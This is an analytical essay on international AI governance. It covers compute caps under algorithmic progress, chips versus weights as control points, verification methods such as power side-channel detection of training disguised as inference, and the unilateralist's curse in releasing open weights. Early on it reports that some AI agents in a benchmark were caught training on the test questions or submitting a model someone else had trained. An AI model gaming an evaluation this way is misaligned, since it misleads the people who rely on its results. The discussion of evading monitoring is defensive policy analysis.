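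AI agents complicate this, because a research ban relies heavily on watching people. In Rank and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, barely more than the unmodified base models. By November 2026, according to *TrainExplorer*, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32%. Anyone with the hardware to run Kimi K3 can have it prepare data, write training code and test variations overnight without a specialist's help.

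So far this is evidence that agents can apply known methods to small models. Inventing a better method is harder, and these tests do not measure it. The agents also need supervision, because Rank and colleagues caught some of them training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already trained.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments will have to control inference too if released models become good enough to invent training methods. Research on small clusters would still be slow, because the agent and its experiments would have to share 16 chips.

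## Whether chips or weights are the better point of control

Most plans for limiting AI development rely on controlling chips. Governments would find the large clusters, count them and check what they are used for, and would mostly leave weights alone. Small undeclared clusters are a weakness in this approach, but weights are harder to control in almost every respect.

### Why most proposals limit chips

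Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the usual case for chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to a model (data, algorithms and skilled people) because large clusters are detectable, their owners can exclude others from using them, their capacity is easy to measure, and very few companies can make the chips.

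Large clusters of chips are much easier to find than weights. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes, and needs a large building and a grid connection. Weights fit on a portable drive and draw no power until someone runs them. A government could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture of a data centre does not show which model it is running.

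Only one company can use a chip at a time, and the owner can unplug it. Anyone who copies a set of weights gets the whole model, and the original holder still has it too. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. An inspector can also count the parameters in a set of weights, but that number is a poor guide to what the model can do, and nobody can count the copies.

Weights are most like chips in having few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Sastry and colleagues also rate trained models "high" on concentration, presumably because few developers can train a frontier model. They rate models "medium" on excludability and "low" on the other two properties. The concentration and excludability ratings are too high for models whose weights have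 been published, because anyone can get those models and pass them on.

The advantages of chips also depend on scale. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave undeclared, draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as 16 homes and too little to stand out in a city's power records. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Chip controls are therefore strong against new training but weak against the use of existing models. Barnett, who helped draft the MIRI agreement, concludes that avoiding training dangerous models would be far cheaper than containing them afterwards.

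Even for training, chips that companies have already sold are harder to control than new ones. Barnett expects governments to track new production much more easily, since all new chips come from a few factories. Smuggled chips are especially hard to track because they leave no formal records.

### The comparison with nuclear material

People often compare AI chips with the materials for nuclear weapons, and Sastry and colleagues explain the comparison in detail. Miners extract uranium ore, and plants process it and enrich it to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models, some harmless and some potentially dangerous. Both processes are long and expensive and depend on a scarce physical input that governments can track.

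The nuclear precedent is encouraging. Governments keep records of nuclear material from the mine to disposal, restrict exports and admit international inspectors. A few states have built weapons regardless, but no terrorist group has ever set one off. Chips are even easier to track in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while 6 to 59 companies make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, according to Sastry and colleagues.

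A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and is still there afterwards. The weights correspond to the enriched uranium, but a developer can give them away and still have them all. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and compare the result with the records, whereas Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, partly because developers routinely save many copies during training, spread over many chips. Two rival states could therefore both honor an agreement to destroy a closed model without either being able to prove it.

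Weights are useless without chips to run them, so controls on chips still limit how many people can use a model and how heavily. Similarly, bomb designs are useless without uranium, and knowing the design has often not been enough to build a weapon. But Sastry and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this. Published weights let someone with moderate skill skip training, which is the expensive step, so downloading them is more like obtaining enriched uranium than a bomb design.

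Chips are also harder to restrict than uranium because so many people have a legitimate use for them. People can use the same chip to run a customer service chatbot, help design a drug or train a dangerous model, while enriched uranium has far fewer uses. Chips are also not radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports cannot find them.

The most serious difference between controlling uranium and controlling chips is how much material a dangerous project needs. Better bomb designs use less uranium, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the computing needed to train a model with a given capability, and so far the amount needed has fallen every year.

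### How better methods shrink a compute cap

Suppose governments agree on a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP because they consider models trained with less to be safe. If better methods divide the computing needed for a given capability by g each year, the cap has to fall at the same rate to keep that capability out of reach:

cap after t years = 10<sup>24</sup> / g<sup>t</sup>

The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 two years later. If the requirement fell threefold each year, the cap would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> after one year, 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two and 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five.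 After a little over four years, it would drop below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft begins to monitor training.

A lower limit on training runs would be easy to write into a treaty but much harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s would need two years for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but only three days for one of 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup>. To make the smaller run take two years, governments would have to cut the limit on undeclared hardware from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one, less computing power than many gaming graphics cards have. Barnett expects controls based on computing to become infeasible if a single consumer card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

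Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. This lets more people afford a cluster just under the declaration limit, though it does not affect a cap stated in FLOP. At that rate, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $135,000 five years later.

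### Whether threefold is the right figure

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, but this appears to rest on the same study, so it is not independent support.

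*The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches a similar figure using a different method. It tracks the price of running open models at a given level of performance and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, finds an improvement of about three times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for this kind of estimate. However, this kind of estimate measures the cost of inference, while a cap on training depends on the cost of training.

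Other recent estimates for training are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra computing raises capability, and attributed the rest of the progress to better methods and data. Their central estimate was a factor of 6 a year, but it depended heavily on the Llama generation used, and the full range was 1 to 50.

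MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the computing needed to match a given level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025, based on the least anyone had used. The median estimate was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 60. This rate is close to the one that matters for a cap, because a developer working below the cap is usually trying to repeat something others have already done. The evidence is thin, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that researchers fit such trends to a handful of models, and that the method has occasionally produced absurd results such as 30,000 times a year. Its author, Anson Ho, has a best guess of 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

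Controlled experiments give lower figures. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and found that efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. The largest runs used only 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and the experiment left out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress.

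Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some algorithmic improvements matter more in larger training runs. By Epoch AI's reading of their results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older kind of network, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending these trends to the much larger runs of 2023 gives an overall efficiency improvement of about 2.1 times a year. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but notes that it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

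The table shows what each estimate would do to a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Cap after five years, in FLOP | Time until the cap is below 10<sup>22</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small pre-training runs | 1.57 | 1.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 | 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 6 years |
| The 2024 estimate, rounded | 3 | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 4 years |
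| Ho and colleagues, 38 tests combined | 6 | 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess with post-training | 10 | 10<sup>19</sup> | 2 years |
| MIRI, matching earlier models | 16 to 60 | 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

The last rows are not realistic forecasts over five years, since they project a short burst of progress far into the future. A cap would also affect the rate of algorithmic progress it has to keep up with. If the biggest gains appear only in large runs, developers who cannot make such runs lose those gains and find it harder to tell which new ideas would work at scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on computing to slow that progress, perhaps substantially.

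*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly argues that past estimates come from years when developers' computing grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to better methods may be due to more computing. It also lists ways around the obstacle, such as learning to predict the results of large runs from small experiments. AI systems that do research could find such methods sooner.

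A yearly factor of three is a reasonable middle estimate for pre-training. It is probably too low for everything developers do to improve models today, and it may be too high if governments enforce both a cap and a ban on research. The length of the pause matters more than the exact figure. Over six months, a yearly factor of 3 reduces the computing needed by a factor of only 1.7, and a yearly factor of 10 reduces it by 3.2. MIRI has in mind a pause lasting decades, and even at the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the cap would have to fall below the monitoring threshold within about six years. A pause that long would have to restrict research as well, or let the permitted models become more capable.

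### What published weights add to efficiency gains

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better training methods. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect lets developers get a better model for the same spending. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers reach them later.

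The delay before others can train similar models gives leading developers time to build defences, though Pilz and colleagues expect this to work less well in biology than in software.

A cap that holds capability constant would remove the performance effect for developers who obey it. The access effect would continue, and more people could reach the limit or secretly exceed it. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern when a technology reaches a natural ceiling, where the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up. They expect a long pause to require global coordination and strict oversight of computing, and doubt that even this would give full control.

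Publishing a model's weights makes the access effect immediate for that model. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million to train. If better methods cut the computing needed threefold each year and hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 each year, the cost of matching such a model would fall by a factor of 3.9 a year and reach $100,000 in about five years. Someone who can download an equivalent model does not have to wait or pay for pre-training.

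People who download open weights get one model, and the limits on chips still matter if they want to train a better one. But distillation from a published model can reduce the compute needed to train the next one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Open weights could therefore make the cap shrink faster, although the estimates above do not show by how much.

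### Attempts to control weights directly

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) tightened the export rules for chips and added a new control on weights. The weights control covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. It also covered some models trained abroad, under a provision that extends American export law to foreign products made with American technology.

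Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule's control on model weights left out those freely available to the public. American export law generally exempts published information, and a licence requirement would not have affected copies already abroad.

The rule's second exemption, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, covered any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, closed models trained with fewer would have fallen outside the control. This made some sense, because a foreign government has little reason to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free. But it meant that a developer anywhere, including in China, could have loosened American controls by publishing a large enough model.

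The exemption measured a model by its training compute, so an efficient model would not have triggered it, however capable it was. DeepSeek's R1, which took only about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would have left the threshold unchanged. Like a compute cap, the threshold would also have become less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match a controlled model a year later with 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and export the result without a licence.

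Companies never had to comply with the weights control. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters until May 15, 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

Later measures and proposals have mostly targeted particular models or their use. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, which critics said could make it a crime to download DeepSeek's models. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic named two models instead of using a FLOP threshold. The following month, officials considered a ban on Chinese open-weight models, but it would have bound only American companies.

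Barnett proposes requiring developers to report their models' capabilities to the government, possibly with inspectors permanently on site, so that officials would know about a dangerous model before anyone could download it. He would also discourage chip sales to small buyers and have them rent computing from large data centres instead, which would make the hardware easier to monitor later.

Controls on chips and weights complement each other because the developers who can train a frontier model are also the ones with large clusters. A government that tracks the clusters knows which companies to ask about their models, and it can forbid a release while there are only a few copies to protect. It cannot do this with developers in countries that do not take part in the controls.

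## What can be verified when fine-tuning and inference need few chips

Two governments that agree to limit AI training will each want proof that the other is complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks: checking how a country uses its declared chips, and checking that it has no undeclared ones. The study finds that states could eventually do both for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Fine-tuning or running a published model can fall far below that scale, since either can take a single chip for an afternoon.

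### Finding the chips

Under the MIRI draft, each country would submit a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, and update it every 90 days. It would also announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance. Inspectors could immediately begin counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this kind of access can often substitute for more advanced technology, most of which needs years of research.

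A country could leave chips off its register, so inspectors would compare the register with sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how many chips can be traced using public information. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, or 5% of the total. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

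Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Satellites can help locate large sites by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and removing that much heat usually takes cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

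Electricity records have the same weakness. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but the load might come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. A load of 100 kilowatts is ordinary for a medium-sized business.

These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. Their evidence comes from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

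### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the operator to log every job. They would rerun a sample of the jobs to check that the log is accurate, then add up the chip time still unaccounted for. If that time is too little for a forbidden training run, the operator has complied.

Inspectors have to account for a larger share of a cluster's chip-hours to rule out a smaller forbidden run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the month to rule one out. For a post-training run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the share rises to more than 99.6%. The small fine-tuning run from the earlier example, at 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, takes less than two chip-hours,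 too few for this kind of accounting to detect.

Repeating someone else's work also means handling their code, data and models. The two sides would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording short digital fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator could later show that the declared jobs match the record, but the method cannot find an undeclared data centre.

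Another approach is to restrict the network connecting chips so that they can run models but not train large ones. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while a chip running a chatbot mainly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing equipment, although the restriction becomes less effective as developers learn to train over slower connections.

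Training also leaves traces in a chip's power use. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp attached a sensor to the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out largely because it includes a step that updates the weights.

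The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. Their improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having seen them in advance. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule.

This result is promising, but the test covered only one chip, models with at most 21 billion parameters, and four disguises, and a government would try more. Even at 97% accuracy, inspectors who read 10,000 chips once each would misjudge about 300, so they would need repeated readings. The experiment shows that inspectors can detect a small training job on a chip they monitor. They would need physical access to install the sensor, because the chip's own power readings pass through software that its owner controls.

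Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from inference, because the model learns from attempts that it generates through inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that generating these attempts in the INTELLECT-2 project used four times as much computing as updating the model. A rule that counts only the updates would miss most of the computing in such a run.

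The table summarises the main methods. Baker and colleagues group the strongest into six layers: on-chip security, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They expect that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so using several would provide a backup if one failed.

| Method | Purpose | Readiness | Main weakness |
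|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, inspectors and cameras | Count declared chips and keep them in place | Available now | Requires access and misses undeclared sites |
| Supply-chain records | Trace chips to their owners | Available now | Smuggled chips leave few records |
| Satellite and power data | Find undeclared sites | Available now | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Network limits | Allow inference but block large training runs | Needs some engineering | Training over slow connections keeps improving |
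| Re-running declared work | Check the operator's log | Needs research and a trusted data centre | May expose commercial or military secrets |
| Network taps and power sensors | Check activity without relying on the owner's software | Early tests | Operators may disguise their work |
| On-chip mechanisms | Report a chip's location or activity | Two to five years away, on a 2025 estimate | A state that has the chip may tamper with it |
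| Interviews and whistleblowers | Reveal hidden sites and false declarations | Available now | People may lie or stay silent |
| National intelligence | Look for violations of any kind | Available now | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Methods that rely on people are among the most useful in the short term. A secret data centre needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification even at 16 chips. That seems optimistic, since two or three people can run a cluster of that size and may all want to keep it secret.

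### What clusters of each size can do

Scher and colleagues judge that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find, those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy, those with 1,000 are uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 are possibly quite difficult. The next table lists these judgements with the time a cluster of each size would take to complete three kinds of training run. The largest run is the size of the one that produced Meta's Llama 3.1, and the other two match the MIRI limits on new training and on post-training.

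| H100-equivalents | How easy to find | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 4 days | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 44 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 15 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 100 | Becoming difficult | 12 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 16 | No declaration required | 76 years | 2 years | 73 days |

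The times assume the same efficiency at every size and ignore whether the model fits in memory, so they are rough.

Frontier pre-training belongs at the top of the table because developers use tens of thousands of chips for it. Even the Llama 3.1 run would take more than a year on a cluster small enough that inspectors might not detect it. That would give inspectors time to follow up sales records and employees time to come forward.

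The MIRI cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is harder to verify because a hundred chips could reach it in four months, and detection becomes difficult at about that number of chips.

Large post-training runs are even harder to verify, since the same hundred chips could reach the MIRI limit in 12 days. Scher and colleagues plan to be monitoring all clusters above 100 chips by day 100 of the agreement, but expect to take two years to find the smaller ones. A cluster just below 100 chips could finish many such runs in that time.

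Small fine-tuning runs are below the smallest scale in the table. The agents in the PostTrainBench study had one H100 for ten hours, and someone removing a small model's safeguards may need no more. Inference can take just as little hardware, depending on the size of the model.

### Which models fit on undeclared chips

A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in the memory of the AI chips. The space they take is simple to calculate:

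memory in gigabytes = weights in billions × bits per weight / 8

At four bits each, Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, just over the 1,280 that 16 H100s can hold. Running the model therefore takes at least 18 H100s, enough to count as a covered cluster.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion weights, which take up 60 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on a single 80-gigabyte H100. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train it, so repeating the run on 16 H100s would take ten years. But anyone with those 16 chips could run 16 copies of the existing model without telling anybody.

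DeepSeek's R1 needs nine H100s to hold its weights. If governments lowered the limit on undeclared clusters to eight H100s, running R1 would require a declared cluster, but running gpt-oss-120b still would not. To cover gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one H100, they would have to monitor every chip with as much memory as an H100.

Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model would fit on an unmonitored cluster, because even frontier models are fairly small. K3 exceeds the memory limit, but only by 120 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the model's size. A memory limit can keep the strongest open-weight models on monitored chips for a while, but smaller models that fit under the limit are likely to match the capabilities those models have today.

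The limit also applies to each cluster separately, so it does not restrict how many people run small models. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that many small deployments could together use as much computing as one very large one without any of them being detectable.

### Training spread across many sites

Large companies can already link big data centres for a single training run, although the comparison so far has assumed that a run happens in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart could share a run drawing 10 gigawatts. This is not much of a problem for inspectors, because each site would be enormous.

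Training over the ordinary internet is more worrying because the participants can be small. The largest such pre-training run as of March 2026 was *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, almost half the MIRI cap.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet still used only about a thousandth of the computing used for the biggest models. The computing used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier training. Epoch AI thinks that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that volunteer and commercial networks are unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade.

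For a strict cap, however, internet-based training should be compared with the cap rather than the frontier. It would need only about twice the compute used for Covenant-72B to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed thresholds using only clusters too small to require reporting. The largest figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from much smaller experiments, but the conclusion for a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs little extrapolation.

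The MIRI definition already treats chips that work on a task together as one cluster, wherever they are, so a developer who scattered them would be breaking the rules, but the violation would be hard to detect. Rahman recommends tracking chips, limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, and relying on whistleblowers and ordinary detective work. He thinks monitoring internet traffic would probably be ineffective.

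Chip tracking is the most useful of these measures, because scattered training wastes computing and so needs more chips in total. It works best if governments begin before the chips have spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if methods for scattered training keep improving, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

### Which rules governments could verify

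Governments could verify a ban on new training runs at or above the scale of Llama 3.1 if they gave inspectors access and tracked most of the world's chips. A determined state might still hide a large site, so verification would provide strong but not conclusive evidence of compliance. That risk would grow over a long agreement as chips and training methods improved.

A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a limit on large post-training runs are only partly verifiable. Inspectors could enforce them reasonably well at declared data centres once the monitoring technology matures. This would cover the big AI companies, which have the most chips and the most experienced researchers, but not a small group with a hundred hidden chips. Use of the largest released models is also partly verifiable, for as long as running them requires a covered cluster.

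Governments could not verify compliance with limits on small fine-tuning runs or on the use of small released models. They could still outlaw either, and most companies would obey, but a rival government would have no good way of knowing how many people had broken the law. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by allowing both activities.

That choice is reasonable only while nobody can cause a catastrophe, or automate much of AI research, just by running a released model. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone can, limits on training are no longer enough.

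Barnett describes two ways to control inference on monitored chips. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon, or check that the chips run only approved models. AI companies already screen their customers' requests for forbidden work, though Scher and colleagues do not know how thoroughly. Reading what people ask an AI system is also far more intrusive than measuring how much power a data centre uses.

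Neither method works on chips that inspectors have not found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that because inference needs relatively few chips, monitoring its content would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. If the dangerous model were closed, governments could begin with the developer's own data centres and try to prevent the weights from leaking. For an open-weight model the size of gpt-oss-120b, they would have to find and monitor individual chips in offices, universities and homes around the world.

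## How one developer's release can defeat everyone else's restraint

Governments would not need to monitor chips in offices and homes if nobody published the weights of a dangerous model. That would require every developer able to train such a model to keep its weights private. If nine companies do so and a tenth publishes an equally capable model, the public still gets the capability.

### Total, best and weakest effort

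The economist Jack Hirshleifer described three kinds of collective task. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how individual contributions, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, combine into a shared good, X:

- **Total effort:** X = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>n</sub>. Cutting carbon emissions works this way, since a tonne saved counts the same wherever it is.
- **Best effort:** X = max(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>). If ten laboratories look for a vaccine, everyone can use the best one.
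- **Weakest effort:** X = min(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>). Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike on their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest dike, however high the others are.

Withholding weights is a weakest-effort task, because the public can use the strongest model anyone has published. Only developers who can beat the best existing open-weight model can raise the capability that is publicly available, so a university that publishes a small model makes no difference.

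The success of a pause in training depends partly on developers' total effort, since each one who stops reduces the computing and new ideas going into AI, even if one rival carries on. But if that rival publishes its model's weights, the pause becomes a weakest-link problem, because others can then use the model without training it themselves.

Hirshleifer reached the fairly hopeful conclusion that although people contribute too little to most shared goods, the shortfall is smaller in weakest-effort tasks than in best-effort ones. In a weakest-effort task such as maintaining an island's dikes, an islander who shirks cannot rely on a neighbour's dike for protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed it.

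The hopeful result applies only partly to weights. An islander saves some labour by building a low dike, but a company that publishes a model can gain users, attention and investment. Suppose a developer places a value of B on a world in which nobody publishes, and would gain g by publishing. If someone else has already published an equally strong model, B is lost, and holding back would sacrifice g without restoring it. If everyone else is withholding, a developer for whom B is larger than g will also withhold as long as it trusts the others, so it mainly needs reassurance. A developer for whom g is larger will publish unless someone penalises it for publishing or pays it not to.

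A developer probably gains most from releasing its weights when no one else does, because it then attracts all the customers who want to run a strong model themselves. This gives holdouts an incentive that the islanders lack. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) treats "mutual restraint", agreement on what states should not do, separately from weakest-link goods.

### The unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning developer can still make a harmful release. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but judge independently whether some action would help. If the action is harmful, the most optimistic member may still take it. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought about two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done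 so but had not, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

If each of n developers has the same independent probability p of publishing, then:

chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Developers | 2% each | 10% each | 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 19% | 51% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 97% |

If ten developers each have a 10% chance of releasing their weights in a single decision, at least one release is more likely than not, even though each developer will probably hold back. If three developers face the same choice every year for five years, again at 10%, the chance of at least one release is 79%.

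The formula depends on assumptions that fit AI developers badly. One is that they decide independently. If ten companies all follow the same government order, the chance of a release is 10%, not 65%. If four Chinese companies follow Beijing's decision and three developers elsewhere decide for themselves, there are four independent decisions instead of seven, and the chance falls from 52% to 34%.

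Developers also differ in how willing they are to publish their models and in how capable those models are. Anthropic keeps its strongest models closed, while Moonshot publishes its own. If each developer decides independently and has its own probability p<sub>i</sub> of publishing, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>). If one developer has a 90% chance of publishing, the chance of at least one release is at least 90%, however cautious the others are. An agreement would therefore have the most effect if it changed the decisions of the few developers who already publish near-frontier models.

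The formula also gives the chance that a model is released, not the chance that the release does harm. If publishing a model is beneficial, it helps that many developers can do it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone dissenters have sometimes been right, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War.

They recommend that people give weight to the fact that others have held back. A developer who is the only one to think a model is safe has reason to suspect a mistake. In one version of their model, each of four members should act only if the benefit looks at least one standard deviation above zero. Groups can also agree to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists halted research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following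 February, where they agreed on guidelines. This is an encouraging precedent for a voluntary pause, but the moratorium lasted less than a year and the scientists were not competing for customers.

### Who can publish a near-frontier model

In July 2026, Interconnects ranked developers by their best available model. The top eight were Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Z.ai, Meta, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Five are American or American-owned, and three are Chinese. The table adds other developers that have published strong models or have permission to do so.

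| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight model | Does it publish its best models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash | Yes so far, with new conditions |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 | Not usually before 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | Registered for open release in October 2026 | Unclear |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b | No |
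| Google | United States | Gemma family | No |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling | Yes, with its first model |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 3 | It did in December 2025 |
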